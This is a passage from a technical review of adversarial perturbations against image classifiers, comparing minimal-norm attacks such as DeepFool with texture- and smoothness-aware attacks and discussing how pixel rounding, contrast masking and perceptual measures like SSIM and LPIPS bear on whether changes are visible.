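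The perturbations that DeepFool and its successors produce extend into the background, which follows from the mathematics and agrees with the illustrations. There appears to be no published measurement, for convolutional networks or vision transformers, of how much of the squared norm lies in the background on typical photographs.

Measuring it would be simple, since hand-drawn masks already exist for thousands of ImageNet pictures. One could also run the same attack three times, on the whole image, the object and the background. For a linear classifier, the three lengths satisfy

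$$\frac{1}{L^2} = \frac{1}{L_O^2} + \frac{1}{L_B^2},$$

and $b$ equals $(L/L_B)^2$. In the four-pixel example, the three terms are 100, 80 and 20. On a real network, a mismatch between the two sides would show that the linear estimate of the object-only cost is unreliable for that image, or that one of the three attacks missed its minimum.

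## When a change in the background can be seen

A minimal L2 perturbation changes background pixels because the network's gradient is nonzero there. Whether a viewer can see the change depends mainly on how many grey levels the pixels change by and how much texture surrounds them. The answer also depends on the test used, because papers use "visible" for at least three different ones.

### Three meanings of "visible"

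Many papers print the difference between the altered image and the original, amplified to fill the displayable range, which makes any perturbation visible. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) stretch each perturbation, one colour channel at a time, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the changes run from −1 to +1 grey level, the stretch multiplies them by 127.5. If one pixel rises by 20 levels and another falls by 20, the factor is only about 6, and the fainter changes nearly vanish. The difference image therefore shows how large each change is relative to the largest ones, which has little to do with whether anyone would notice the perturbation in the altered image.

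A change is visible in the usual sense if a viewer can see it in the altered image itself, shown alone or next to the original. Seeing it is much easier with the original for comparison. Zhang and colleagues consider it hard to tell from a single picture whether it has been slightly altered, and they propose an intermediate test. The viewer gets only the altered image, but a filter first magnifies its local contrast.

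### From L2 norms to grey levels

Published L2 norms are hard to picture because they add up changes over the whole image. For an image with $n$ colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in grey levels is

$$s = \frac{255\,\|r\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 norm of 1 corresponds to about 0.66 grey levels per value. The same norm corresponds to 4.6 levels for a CIFAR-10 image and 9.1 for a 28 by 28 MNIST digit. The table converts to grey levels the median norms that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reported in their comparison of attacks.

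| Network | Attack | L2 norm | Grey levels (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | DeepFool | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial perturbations, ImageNet | SuperDeepFool | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial perturbations, ImageNet | DeepFool | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.41 |
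| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Network trained for certified robustness, MNIST | SuperDeepFool | 1.37 | 12 |
| Network trained for certified robustness, MNIST | DeepFool | 5.31 | 48 |

Perturbations with the same Euclidean norm can differ in visibility. At SuperDeepFool's norm of 0.09, the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in grey levels, is seven times as large on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, because a CIFAR-10 image has 49 times fewer values. For a fixed norm, this change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values.

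Fooling ordinary MNIST networks also takes large changes. Zhang and colleagues attacked one with an L2 version of projected gradient descent and found an average norm of 1.71, or 16 grey levels. They tried only a small set of perturbation lengths, so the true minimum is probably lower.

Some MNIST perturbations are larger than the distance between two real digits. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a 7 and a 9 from the dataset whose L2 distance is only 3.21. DeepFool's median perturbation on the certified network is 5.31, which is too large to be called imperceptible.

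The root-mean-square change can be small even when a few colour values change a lot. These larger changes occur where the gradient is steep. An L2 norm of 0.31 could change a single colour value by 79 levels if all the others stayed the same. If a fraction $p$ of the values carries the whole perturbation, the root-mean-square change among them is $s/\sqrt{p}$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square change over all values. If $p$ is 1%, DeepFool's 0.2 levels become 2 and SuperDeepFool's 0.06 become 0.6.

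The root-mean-square change in the background alone is $s\sqrt{b/a}$, where $b$ is the background's share of the squared norm and $a$ is the fraction of the image that the background fills. If half of the squared norm falls on a background that fills 80% of the image, the background changes by $0.79s$. A perturbation that is denser on the object is thus slightly weaker than average in the background, and a viewer who sees it there is probably looking at a local peak or a very smooth surface.

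### What rounding removes

Saving an image in an ordinary file format rounds each pixel value to a whole grey level, which removes any change smaller than half a level. Unless SuperDeepFool's typical perturbation on ResNet-50 has peaks far above its average, the saved file would be identical to the original, so there would be no change to see or to magnify with a filter.

In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) calculated how rounding changes a perturbation's size. They modelled the perturbation as a vector of fixed length and random direction, so the individual changes are roughly normally distributed. When the changes are large, the rounding error acts as independent noise and raises the mean squared change from $s^2$ to $s^2 + 1/12$. This approximation fails for small changes, and rounding shrinks the perturbation when the mean squared change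 is below 0.08 (a root-mean-square change of about 0.28 levels).

Under this model, only about 1.2% of the values change by half a level or more at 0.2 levels. Rounding moves those values by one full level and returns the rest to the original, which leaves a root-mean-square change of about 0.11. At 0.53 levels, the figure for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, about a third of the values change after rounding. Real gradients are probably more uneven than the model assumes, so a few more of DeepFool's changes should survive.

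*DMS* (2024) lists truncation, which drops the digits after the decimal point, as one of the usual ways to produce whole numbers. It treats the resulting loss of information as a cause of failed attacks, but truncation can also enlarge a perturbation. For example, if an attack lowers a value of 120 by 0.01, truncation makes it 119. If half of the changes are negative, truncation turns even the faintest perturbation into a darkening with a root-mean-square size of about 0.7 levels.

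Rounding can also restore the original label, because minimum-norm attacks stop just past the decision boundary. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) notes that rounding sometimes moves the perturbed image back into the region of the true class. Rounding has little effect on larger perturbations.

Bonnet and colleagues designed a better conversion. For each colour value, their method chooses between the whole levels just above and just below the attack's output. If $u$ is the attack's change to that value, $q$ the adjustment that makes it whole, and $g$ the gradient of a loss that is lower when the attack is more successful, the method minimises

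$$(u + q)^2 + \lambda g q.$$

The first term keeps the change small, while the second keeps it effective. With $\lambda = 0$, every value moves to the level nearer the original, which erases any perturbation whose changes are all smaller than one level. A binary search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that changes the label, using at most 18 forward passes in the ImageNet experiments. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) describes a version in which each value can also take levels further away.

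In the published examples, the attack needed larger changes to succeed in a valid image file. For three photographs attacked on an ordinary ResNet-50, simple rounding left changes of 0.23, 0.31 and 0.33 levels, and the network returned the original labels. The new method produced changes of 0.32, 0.51 and 0.42 levels, and the labels changed. If every altered value moves by one level, a root-mean-square change of 0.32 means that about 10% of the values were altered. Bonnet and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible, though they did not test this with viewers.

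They also checked 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that 88% proposed attacks whose output was not a valid image. The pictures in those papers had their pixel values rounded for publication, so they may no longer have fooled the network. A printed example is therefore a poor test of whether the original perturbation was visible.

A network accepts fractional pixel values, and a 2017 attack competition allowed them. Bonnet and colleagues argue, however, that an attacker can supply such values only to a private copy of the network. To fool the same classifier on a public website, the attacker has to upload an image file.

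### How large a change must be to show

For a plain background, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, use a formula for the "just noticeable distortion", the change below which people see nothing. They cite earlier work on video coding for it. With $L$ for the brightness of the surroundings on the 0-to-255 scale, the threshold in grey levels is

$$T(L) = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{L/127}\right) + 3 & \text{if } L \le 127, \\[4pt] \dfrac{3}{128}(L - 127) + 3 & \text{if } L > 127. \end{cases}$$

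The threshold is lowest at mid-grey, where a change of 3 levels is just noticeable. It rises to 20 levels at black and 6 at white, and is about 5 for a bright sky at $L = 200$. The formula departs from Weber's law in dark areas. Under that law, the smallest noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the background intensity, so the threshold would be lowest at black.

Minimal perturbations on ordinary ImageNet networks are far below these visibility thresholds. DeepFool's average change of 0.2 levels is a fifteenth of the lowest threshold, 3 levels, and even a peak ten times the average would be below it. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a peak four to six times the average would reach 3 levels, so faint spots in a smooth mid-grey area are plausible. The same is true for DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

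Visible changes are likely on MNIST. The average change of 12 levels is below the threshold for pure black, but Liu and colleagues set $L$ to the brightest value among a pixel and its eight neighbours, so the threshold next to a white stroke is 6.

Visibility depends on the viewing conditions. A threshold measured at one distance and screen brightness does not apply exactly at others, and enlarging a 32 by 32 picture turns each altered pixel into a block that is much easier to see.

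Research on fixed-budget attacks often uses larger budgets, which are above these thresholds. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes a limit of 8 grey levels per value as common and the resulting change as "hardly visible to human". By the formula, however, a change of 8 levels exceeds the threshold wherever the surroundings are brighter than about 63, as they are in most of a daylight photograph.

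Examples from Bonnet and colleagues fit the formula better than that description does. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, their method had to change the same three photographs by 6.9 to 9.7 levels, and they judged the distortion visible, but they chose these photographs as worst cases. A change of 6.9 levels corresponds to an L2 norm of more than 10, while SuperDeepFool's median norm on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 0.80.

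### Why sky shows a change that grass hides

The formula for $T(L)$ accounts for brightness but not texture. One pattern makes another harder to see when both have similar scale and orientation, an effect vision scientists call contrast masking. The standard explanation is that the response of cells in the visual system levels off as contrast rises, so adding a faint pattern changes the response clearly on a blank surface but very little where contrast is already strong.

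Suppose that neighbouring pixels vary with a standard deviation of 1 grey level in a patch of sky and 20 levels in a patch of grass. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels to both raises the total to $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = 2.24$ in the sky, more than double, but only to 20.1 in the grass, an increase of half a percent.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect by changing a 3 by 3 pixel block by 100 levels. The change is easy to spot in a smooth region and difficult to recognise in a textured one. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) reproduces a similar demonstration from a review published in 2000, with identical noise added to the sky and rocks of one photograph. The noise is more noticeable in the sky.

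Adversarial perturbations behave the same way. Ho and Wookey attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images with the fast gradient sign method and judged the results themselves. Most looked the same as the originals. In the few that did not, the smooth regions showed scattered coloured specks, which they call "rainbow snow".

On an ImageNet photograph, Liu and colleagues found artefacts in the sky just above the water after attacks with L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and a newer method that takes account of colour and edges. The artefacts were visible only on close inspection. The attacks were meant to make the classifier output a chosen label, "breakwater", and such targeted perturbations generally have larger Euclidean norms than untargeted ones.

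Liu and colleagues quantify masking by dividing the perceived size of a change by the standard deviation in the surrounding 3 by 3 window. In the example above, the same change would count 20 times as much in the sky as in the grass. This formula is a modelling choice, not a measured threshold. It fails on a perfectly flat patch, where the standard deviation is zero and the weighted change becomes infinite.

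Texture masks changes, whether it is in the object or the background. A bird's feathers hide changes that would be visible in the clear sky behind it. When a white plate sits on a patterned tablecloth, changes are easier to see on the plate. Ho and Wookey found that images with little texture anywhere offered too few places to hide a perturbation, and that restricting the attack to those places made the result look worse.

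### Magnifying local contrast

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether someone with only one image could tell that it had been attacked. Their "adversarial magnification" replaces each pixel value $x$ with

$$\text{mag}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\beta\sigma + (1 - \beta)\,\sigma_\Omega}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation around the pixel, and $\sigma_\Omega$ is the standard deviation of the whole image. The local values come from a bilateral filter, which gives more weight to pixels that are close by and similar in colour, so that pixels on the far side of an edge count for little. (The paper prints $\sigma$ with an exponent of −1/2, but a standard deviation requires +1/2.)

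The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the filter evens out local contrast, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.8. In a region as varied as the whole image, the denominator equals $\sigma_\Omega$. In a perfectly flat region it is $0.2\,\sigma_\Omega$, so the filter makes deviations there five times as strong as it would in the varied region.

They applied the filter to one photograph and to copies altered by several popular attacks. Noisy patterns appeared in the magnified copies but not in the magnified original. One of the patterns was recognisable as a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a network on many images. An attack can evade this test by making its change as smooth as the surrounding picture.

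The filter works best on perturbations larger than minimal ones. In the same paper's benchmark on Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an average L2 norm of 4.91, or 2.4 grey levels. In the earlier example of sky and grass, if $\sigma_\Omega$ is 50 levels and the bilateral weights are ignored, a change of 2.4 levels makes the magnified variation 2.3 times as strong in the sky but only 0.3% stronger in the grass.

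That benchmark did not include DeepFool. Its typical change of 0.2 levels on ResNet-50 would strengthen the magnified variation in the sky by about 2%, and rounding would then remove most of that change. A viewer would be unlikely to notice it, although Zhang and colleagues point out that an algorithm might still detect statistical traces that people can't see.

### What viewers notice

Two pictures can look alike and still be far apart in an $L_p$ norm. Few people would notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel. But if the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels and its horizontally adjacent pixels differ by 10 grey levels in root-mean-square terms, the L2 distance between the two versions is about 15, nearly 50 times DeepFool's median perturbation on ResNet-50.

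Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) question the field's use of $L_p$ norms as measures of similarity in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as showing through user studies that $L_p$ norms are "largely unsuitable", and add that more sophisticated measures also have limits. Goodfellow makes a related point without a user study, giving MNIST examples in which a digit is closer to one from another class than to a noisy copy of itself under the L0, L1 and L2 norms.

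Liu and colleagues altered 15 CIFAR-10 images with three black-box attacks that change individual pixels, producing 150 versions with each attack. They asked 60 participants to compare the altered images with the originals and gave them five seconds to score each one from 0 (no difference) to 10 (complete difference). GreedyFool, the team's own attack, had the lowest average score in every class. The one-pixel attack, which does not account for human vision, had the highest in most classes.

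The study supports the idea that texture and brightness matter, because GreedyFool chooses pixels by a measure that combines both with colour. It does not test minimal L2 perturbations, which make small changes to nearly every pixel instead of large changes to one or two.

The team's own figures also show that that perceptual measure and the L2 norm can rank the visibility of changes differently. In one image, a change with an L2 norm of 210 grey levels had a perceptual value of 0.34, while in another, a change of 93 levels had a value of 1.01. These figures alone do not show which ranking is right. By the perceptual measure, GreedyFool's altered dog was also more visible than a rival attack's in the published examples (1.01 against 0.53), although participants gave GreedyFool the lower average score for that class.

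*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgements instead of a norm to guide an evolutionary search for altered pictures. This avoids having to choose a formula for visibility, but someone has to look at pictures throughout the search.

### SSIM, LPIPS and colour difference

Researchers who want a formula closer to human vision than an $L_p$ norm often use one of three kinds of measure. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images:

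$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance in each window, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the windows, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, $C_2$ is normally about 58.5.

SSIM includes a form of contrast masking. If an attack adds independent noise of $s$ levels to a patch with standard deviation $\sigma$ and leaves its mean alone, the score becomes

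$$\frac{2\sigma^2 + C_2}{2\sigma^2 + s^2 + C_2}.$$

With 2 levels of noise, this gives a similarity of 0.938 for the sky and 0.995 for the grass. The loss of similarity is about 13 times as large in the sky, whereas the L2 norm counts both changes equally. But a common version of SSIM uses only brightness, so it can miss specks that differ from the sky mainly in colour.

Colour-difference measures such as CIEDE2000 give the distance between two colours on a scale designed so that equal distances look equally large. They compare one pixel at a time, so they ignore texture and rate a change on sky the same as one on grass if the colours are the same. Liu and colleagues criticise an attack based on such a measure for leaving out texture. Their own measure handles colour more crudely, with fixed weights that make a change in green count about five times as much as one in blue.

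The rule that people notice brightness more than hue may also be unreliable for fine noise. Ho and Wookey tried to hide perturbations by changing only the hue. When they removed the brightness component exactly, the attack generally failed. An approximate version succeeded, but they found its coloured texture more noticeable than the result of the ordinary attack.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained network and compares the activations in several layers, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It can therefore detect patterns and textures that pixel-by-pixel formulas miss. But such a network's activations can also change greatly in response to image changes that people cannot see.

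LPIPS may also understate changes in the background if Azizmalayeri and Rohban are right that the layers it uses respond mainly to the object. A visible speckle in an empty sky could then add less to the LPIPS distance than an invisible change to a bird's feathers.

SSIM is the measure most clearly expected to match viewers' judgements of a faint change in a flat background, because it is the only one of the three with an explicit term for local contrast. This expectation is based on the formulas. Liu and colleagues compared their measure only with $L_p$ norms, so their results from 60 participants do not rank SSIM, LPIPS and colour difference.

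## Attacks that keep the change out of flat regions

Because of contrast masking, a change that disappears in grass can show in a clear sky, even though its L2 norm is the same in both places. Some attacks therefore penalize changes to flat regions more heavily. Others filter the perturbation, forbid changes in certain places, or replace the L2 norm with a measure of colour difference. None of them can produce a perturbation with an L2 norm below the minimum, and few of their designers have asked viewers whether the result is harder to see.

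### Weighted norms

Suppose that each pixel value has a price $c_i > 0$ and the attack minimises $\sum_i c_i r_i^2$. For a linear classifier, the perturbation must still satisfy $w \cdot r = -f(x)$. Writing $s_i = \sqrt{c_i}\, r_i$ turns this into an ordinary L2 problem whose gradient entries are $w_i/\sqrt{c_i}$, and the projection formula then gives

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_j w_j^2/c_j}\cdot\frac{w_i}{c_i}.$$

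Each change is now proportional to $w_i/c_i$ instead of $w_i$. In the earlier example with four pixels and gradient $(4, 2, 2, 1)$, setting $c_i = 4$ for the two background pixels and $c_i = 1$ for the others gives changes of 0.094, 0.047, 0.012 and 0.006. The background share falls from 20% to 1.5%, and the perturbation's L2 norm rises by 6%, from 0.100 to 0.106. Leaving the background unchanged would instead raise the norm by 12%.

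In general, if the background share without weights is $b$, a price of $c$ on the background multiplies the length by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - b + b/c^2}}{1 - b + b/c}.$$

| Background share, no weights | Background share, $c = 4$ | Relative length, $c = 4$ | Relative length, background untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.25 | 2.24 |

When most of the gradient lies in the background, a moderate penalty on background changes is a much better tradeoff than a ban. If the background holds 80% of the squared gradient norm, banning changes there more than doubles the perturbation's length. Weighting squared background changes by a factor of 4 adds only a quarter to the length and still cuts the background's share of the squared perturbation norm from 80% to 20%.

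DeepFool can use the same formula at every step, replacing $w$ with its current gradient difference. In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) point out that DeepFool and many other attacks can account for texture and colour by changing the norm they use internally.

The weights $c_i$ can be computed from the image. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the pixels around pixel $i$, setting $c_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$ measures each change relative to the local texture. In the earlier example, where $\sigma$ is 1 grey level in the sky and 20 in the grass, a grass pixel changes 400 times as much as a sky pixel with the same gradient. This more than compensates for the difference in texture, since the grass still changes 20 times as much as the sky when each change is divided by the local $\sigma$.

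Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, use a weighted norm for a purpose unrelated to human vision. They test classifiers of particle-physics data, where a change is plausible if it is small compared with the measurement uncertainty $\sigma_i$. Their attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \beta\,\big(p(x+r) - g\big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of input values, $p$ is the network's score for the original class, and $g$ is the desired score, usually 0. With the default $\beta = 1$, leaving the input unchanged costs at most 1, so at the minimum the root-mean-square change cannot exceed one uncertainty. If changing the label would take more than that, the attack leaves the label as it is.

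Scaling all the uncertainties up or down then shows how robust a classification is. Flek and colleagues applied this test to seven events that the IceCube observatory at the South Pole had classified as tau neutrinos. When the uncertainty was 10% of each recorded signal, the attack changed the classification of one event. The other six changed only when the uncertainty was about ten times larger, which the experiment rules out.

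On MNIST, the attack sets each pixel's uncertainty in proportion to its brightness. Black pixels have zero uncertainty and cannot change, so the whole perturbation falls on the digit's strokes. This keeps the change out of the flat background only because that background is black. Under the same rule, in a photograph of a dark bird against a bright sky, a sky pixel at level 200 would change 16 times as much as a bird pixel at level 50 with the same gradient.

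### Smoothed Carlini–Wagner

Zhang and colleagues let the perturbation enter flat regions but require it to be smooth there. They compare this with digital watermarking, where an invisible signal can be stronger in texture and along contours than in flat regions.

Their method treats the image as a graph with one node per pixel. The link $a_{ij}$ between two pixels is strong if they are close together and have similar colours, so links are strong within a sky and weak across the outline of a bird. Given any perturbation $z$, the filter returns the $r$ that minimises

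$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{D_i}} - \frac{r_j}{\sqrt{D_j}}\right)^2 + (1-\alpha)\sum_i (r_i - z_i)^2, \qquad D_i = \sum_j a_{ij}.$$

The first term penalises differences between strongly linked pixels, and the second keeps $r$ close to $z$. A final rescaling preserves the overall size of the changes. On ImageNet, $\alpha$ was 0.997, which made the smoothing very strong.

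For two pixels linked only to each other, the filter replaces $z_1$ with $(z_1 + \alpha z_2)/(1 + \alpha)$, and likewise for $z_2$. If both change by 4 grey levels in the same direction, the filter preserves both changes. If one rises by 4 levels and the other falls by 4, the filter shrinks each change to 0.006 levels. The filter therefore removes speckle from a clear sky but allows a gradual tint. Nothing in the method lowers the background share, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that share.

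The attack runs Carlini–Wagner on $z$ and passes every iterate through the filter before it reaches the network. Zhang and colleagues considered adding a smoothness penalty to the objective instead, but rejected it because the links between pixels are short, so smoothness would take many iterations to spread across the image.

They tested the attack on Inception v3 and ResNetV2-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs from a 2017 competition, and on a small MNIST network. Each cell gives the mean L2 norm of the successful perturbations and the success rate.

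| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNetV2-50 | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.91; 99% | 9.84; 99% | 2.49; 100% |
| Smoothed Carlini–Wagner | 3.00; 99% | 5.99; 98% | 1.97; 100% |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.80; 100% | 3.63; 100% | 1.71; 100% |
| Smoothed projected gradient descent | 2.10; 96% | 4.80; 93% | 3.36; 97% |

Smoothing seems to shorten Carlini–Wagner's perturbations by 39% on Inception v3. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who expected an extra constraint to lengthen the perturbations. The constraint cannot have made the minimum smaller, because every smooth perturbation is also available to the ordinary attack. The ordinary attack must have stopped far from the minimum, and projected gradient descent confirms this with a mean norm of 1.80.

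Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimiser may handle the length penalty badly. The learning rate could also have contributed, because Adam's first step moves every variable by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. At their setting of 0.1, this shifts a mid-grey Inception v3 input by an L2 distance of about 13, far past the decision boundary, and later steps then have to bring it back towards the boundary.

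In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) ran Carlini–Wagner on the same images and architecture with a learning rate of 0.01, and their perturbations had a mean Euclidean norm of 0.92. Unless the two teams scaled their pixels differently, the baseline perturbations in the smoothing experiment were about five times too long.

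Comparing the smoothed attacks with projected gradient descent gives a fairer estimate of how much smoothness adds to a perturbation's length. The best smoothed result is 17% longer on Inception v3, 32% longer on ResNetV2-50 and 15% longer on MNIST. The two ImageNet figures exclude the 4% and 7% of images on which the smoothed attack failed. These estimates are rough, because better optimisation could shorten either kind of perturbation.

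Smoothed projected gradient descent did badly on MNIST because the version tested simply filters the gradient before each step. On large black or white areas, the filtered gradient bears little relation to the original, so the steps do little to change the label. One of the longest perturbations on ImageNet came from a photograph that was flat along stripes. All the pixels in a stripe had to change almost together, which left few possible directions for the perturbation.

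Zhang and colleagues also attacked an Inception v3 trained on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method. Smoothed Carlini–Wagner succeeded on 75% of the images, compared with 95% for the plain attack and 100% for projected gradient descent. Its mean L2 norm was lower than plain Carlini–Wagner's, 6.22 against 6.43, but each mean covers only the attack's own successes. The smoothed attack's mean therefore leaves out a quarter of the images, probably the hardest. The lower success rate may mean that some images had no smooth perturbation of reasonable length, or that the search missed it. On an MNIST network with the same kind of training, the smoothed attack succeeded more often than the plain one, 99% against 93%, so the search does affect the success rate.

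The evidence that smoothing hides the perturbation is a set of magnified images from Zhang and colleagues in which the smoothed perturbation does not show. They describe it as "totally invisible" except in the worst cases, but they did not test this with other viewers.

### SmoothFool

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *SmoothFool*, build smoothness into DeepFool. Each round runs DeepFool to find a point $x_p$ near the decision boundary and computes the gradient difference $w$ there. It then blurs $w$ with a Gaussian filter to get $\tilde{w}$, and moves along $\tilde{w}$ as far as the linearised boundary:

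$$r = \frac{w \cdot (x_p - x)}{w \cdot \tilde{w}}\,\tilde{w}.$$

If the label has not changed, another round starts from the new point.

For a linear classifier, this perturbation is $1/\cos\varphi$ times as long as the minimum, where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $\tilde{w}$. The increase depends on how much of the gradient the blur removes. An ideal filter that kept a fraction $q$ of the gradient's squared norm and removed the rest would make the perturbation $1/\sqrt{q}$ times as long. The same formula applies to an object-only perturbation, except that $q$ is then the fraction in object pixels instead of the fraction in coarse patterns.

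Network gradients are mostly fine-grained, so a smooth perturbation can need a much larger norm. The SmoothFool paper measures roughness by blurring a perturbation with a Gaussian one pixel wide and computing the squared norm of what the blur removes, as a share of the perturbation's squared norm. On VGG16, an ImageNet network, this share was 87% for DeepFool and 5% for SmoothFool. The table gives mean L2 norms with a filter two pixels wide. Both attacks fooled the networks on more than 99.9% of images.

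| Network | DeepFool | SmoothFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.28 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| VGG-F, CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 1.60 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 7.6 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.23 | 2.32 | 1.9 |

The SmoothFool paper states in its text that its perturbations are only 1.8 times as long as DeepFool's, which does not match its own results for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The ratio is probably higher on CIFAR-10 because two pixels are a much larger part of a 32-pixel image. DeepFool's perturbations are longer than the minimum, so SmoothFool's exceed the minimum length by a larger factor than these ratios.

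Clipping each pixel separately to the valid range would create sharp edges in a smooth perturbation. SmoothFool instead blurs the excess and subtracts it from the pixel and its neighbours, repeating this until every value is valid.

SmoothFool applies the same blur everywhere, whereas the graph filter depends on the image. In a clear sky, both produce gradual changes. In fur or grass, where the texture would hide noise, the graph filter still allows it, but SmoothFool removes it and needs a perturbation with a larger norm to compensate. At the outline of a bird, the graph filter lets the change stop abruptly, while SmoothFool's change spreads from the bird into the sky. With a very wide blur, SmoothFool's perturbation is almost a constant shift in each colour channel across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, SmoothFool still fooled the network on half of the images when the blur was about as wide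 as the image.

Dabouei and colleagues wanted perturbations that survive printing, get past defences that remove noise, and could pass for natural effects such as shadows. Making the change invisible was not their main aim. They argue that a smooth perturbation can be larger because it is less noticeable than noise of the same size. They measured the perturbation's roughness and L2 norm, but did not ask viewers how noticeable it was.

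### Changing only textured pixels

Bassett and colleagues set a separate cap for each pixel. A Sobel filter, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, gives every pixel an edge weight $e_i$ between 0 and 1. The attack moves each pixel's colour by exactly $\alpha e_i$ in the direction given by the gradient. Where the image is perfectly flat, $e_i$ is 0 and the pixel does not change. The size of the gradient does not affect how far a pixel moves, so the attack resembles a texture-aware version of the fast gradient sign method and does not search for the shortest perturbation.

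On a photograph of a submarine, the edge-weighted attack produced a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.77, compared with 3.82 for the fast gradient sign method and 1.89 for L-BFGS. Its L1 norm was 37% lower than the fast method's because it changed fewer pixels by larger amounts. Across 100 images, the edge-weighted attack succeeded on 91% and the fast method on 100%. Computing the edges added almost nothing to the running time.

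Bassett and colleagues used NIMA, a network trained to predict how people rate the quality of a picture, in place of a study with viewers. NIMA's rating changed least for their attack. They also inspected the submarine photograph themselves and found artefacts in the sky near the water for every attack except their own. In what appears to be the same photograph, Liu and colleagues found artefacts from the edge-weighted attack but none from their own, GreedyFool. Both inspections are weak evidence because each group judged its own attack, without independent viewers.

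GreedyFool starts with 200 random candidates, each a pixel position and a new colour, and improves them over 60 generations of an evolutionary search. A candidate's score is the drop in the network's confidence divided by a measure of how visible the change is, which is high in flat regions. The attack then applies the best candidates one after another until the label changes. It needs no information from the network except its confidence, and it succeeded on all 1,000 test images, though one ImageNet picture took about 95 seconds.

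In ten published CIFAR-10 examples, GreedyFool changed one or two pixels per image, with L2 norms from 2 to 462 grey levels and a median of 84, or 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale. SuperDeepFool's median was 0.09. The two attacks were tested on different CIFAR-10 networks, so the comparison is loose, but confining the change to one or two pixels seems to make its L2 norm several times as large. GreedyFool is the only one of these attacks with published scores from a sizeable group of viewers, but that study did not include minimal L2 perturbations.

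An unrelated attack with the same name, from *GreedyFool: Distortion-Aware Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020), learns where noise is hard to see instead of using a formula. One network gives every pixel a visibility score, and random noise of up to 8 grey levels is added mainly where the score is low. A second network is trained to distinguish the noisy picture from a clean one, and the first is trained to make that harder. A small penalty on the scores keeps the first network from rating every pixel as too visible to change.

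The attack multiplies the gradient by a factor based on this map. The factor is 0 for the 30% of pixels with the highest visibility, 1 for the 25% with the lowest, and in between for the rest. The attack adds pixels in order of the weighted gradient until the label changes, then removes any that aren't needed to keep the label changed. Because the cut-offs are fixed percentages, they do not adapt to how much of a picture is flat. If clear sky fills 80% of a photograph, the attack can still change sky pixels that cover at least half of the photograph.

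With changes limited to 10 grey levels on ImageNet, the attack altered a median of 222.5 pixels, compared with 615 for SparseFool. The 222.5-pixel change has an L2 norm of at most about 1.0. Without the limit, the median fell to 27 pixels. The visibility map reflects what a network trained on noise can detect, which may differ from what people notice.

Ho and Wookey use a simpler rule to restrict the fast gradient sign method to detailed areas. For each colour value in a pixel, they compute its difference from the average of the values above and below, and from the average of the values to the left and right, and keep the smaller difference. The attack may change the pixel only if the largest of its three results, one per colour, exceeds 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. Keeping the smaller difference excludes pixels along a straight vertical or horizontal edge, since they match their neighbours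 in one direction. The edge-weighted attack would change those pixels, including the ones on the sky side of an outline.

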